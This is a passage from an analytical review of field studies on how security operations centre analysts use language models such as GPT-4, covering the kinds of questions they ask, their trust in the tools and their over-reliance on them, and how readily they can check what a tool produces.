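Analysts who can ask a language model anything rarely ask it for a judgement. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about computer commands, usually what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious.

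Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence and context to recommendations, so that they can decide for themselves. They advise designers to show the evidence by default and leave out the verdict. *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary from CSIRO, the Australian research agency that worked on the project, draws the same conclusion and announces a follow-up that will use two years of data.

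A simpler possible explanation for the 4% figure is that analysts did not ask GPT-4 whether an incident was an attack because they knew it had little basis for judging. This version could not see the company's systems or the internet, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. By contrast, the South Florida analysts had a tool that could search the logs, and they kept two-thirds of its verdicts.

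The number of requests for verdicts is also an incomplete measure of GPT-4's influence on analysts. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended a next step without being asked. An analyst who reads that a command "is trying to login" without a password has more or less received a verdict. The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or whether they changed anyone's decision.

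Use of the chatbot varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 were light users. Of the 13 who stopped within two months, three did so around the time of an apparent failure, such as two wrong answers in a row or a refusal to help. But two other analysts kept using it for months after apparent errors. Nobody interviewed the analysts who stopped, so their reasons are unknown.

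### What practitioners say, and what they do

*Navigating Autonomy*, a 2024 study, interviewed 27 security experts, most of them senior managers. They said they would divide work between people and AI according to what each did well, but they found it harder to decide how independently an AI tool should act. That decision depended on the task, the benefits, the risks and their trust in the tool. Their trust depended largely on how transparent the tool was.

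*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on conversations with 25 practitioners from every kind of SOC role. Most valued language models for repetitive work, such as writing reports and summarising threat information, but a majority rejected them for core decisions, including detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was one of their main concerns.

The South Florida analysts seem to contradict this, since they let a language model analyse incidents and filed much of what it wrote. One of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." But they were volunteers, and they still signed every report. The practitioners in the interviews may also have been imagining a tool that makes decisions by itself. A manager who asks only about attitudes could still ban language models from incident analysis in a SOC where analysts use one every day.

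*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts' attitudes toward new tools changed. Two doctoral students joined the security team of a multinational company for six months and built language-model tools with its analysts. One tool wrote database queries to search logs. Its first version relied on generic examples from the software vendor and could not take in alert details, so it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work. They used it more after the researchers added a box for pasting in logs and a collection of the analysts' own queries. The analysts' director had told them to contribute those queries, so management encouragement may also have helped.

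According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They considered whether they could quickly inspect a result and compare it with what they already knew, whether similar inputs produced similar outputs, and whether the tool saved more effort than it took to check. The study does not report how often analysts rejected a tool for giving inconsistent answers, or whether those answers were usually right.

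The tools differed in how easily analysts could check them. One suggested queries, which an analyst can run to see within seconds whether they find the expected records. Another wrote an account of what had caused an incident, which is much harder to test. The researchers instructed this second tool to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing, and analysts liked the tool. One new recruit began investigations with it to "get an approach". This may be a good way to learn, but earlier research found that deciding before seeing a tool's answer reduces over-reliance, and the recruit did the reverse.

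### Checkable evidence and accounts of reasoning

These studies suggest that analysts care more about evidence they can check than about how a model reached its conclusion. Sandia's analysts mostly ignored a list of the features behind a verdict and relied on other sources. The university's analysts began to use the Companion seriously when it showed them the pages it had consulted. They asked it for raw evidence in six tickets and to explain its reasoning in only one.

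These comparisons are less decisive than they look. Sandia's explanations were in a separate program, while the Companion's screenshots were in the draft itself, so convenience could account for much of the difference. The Companion also displayed each step of its reasoning and the raw result of every search, so analysts could read an explanation without asking for one, and nobody recorded how often they did. One analyst said they would need to see how the Companion had reached its conclusion before trusting it more. No study has given the same analysts source evidence for some alerts and an account of the model's reasoning for others.

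The only request for an explanation was also unusually valuable, because it appears to have exposed the invented web address. The analyst asked for the source of one claim and could then look for that source in the search results. An operator reviewing the laptop's isolation could similarly ask which log entry showed the 2 GB transfer and look for it in the log. A general account of why the defence classified the transfer as suspicious might be just as persuasive if the transfer had never happened.

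None of the field studies measured what analysts do when a tool gives two verdicts on the same case. In the university's records, analysts restarted 14 of the 108 tickets in a new session, nine of them with different instructions and one with a different model. Banstola and colleagues do not report how often the verdict changed. Repeating a run can be a useful check, but it also lets analysts choose the answer they prefer. If a tool wrongly calls a particular attack harmless in 20% of runs, an analyst who reruns every "malicious" verdict once will see "harmless" 36% of the time. If the analyst files only the second draft, the final report does not show that the first had a different verdict.
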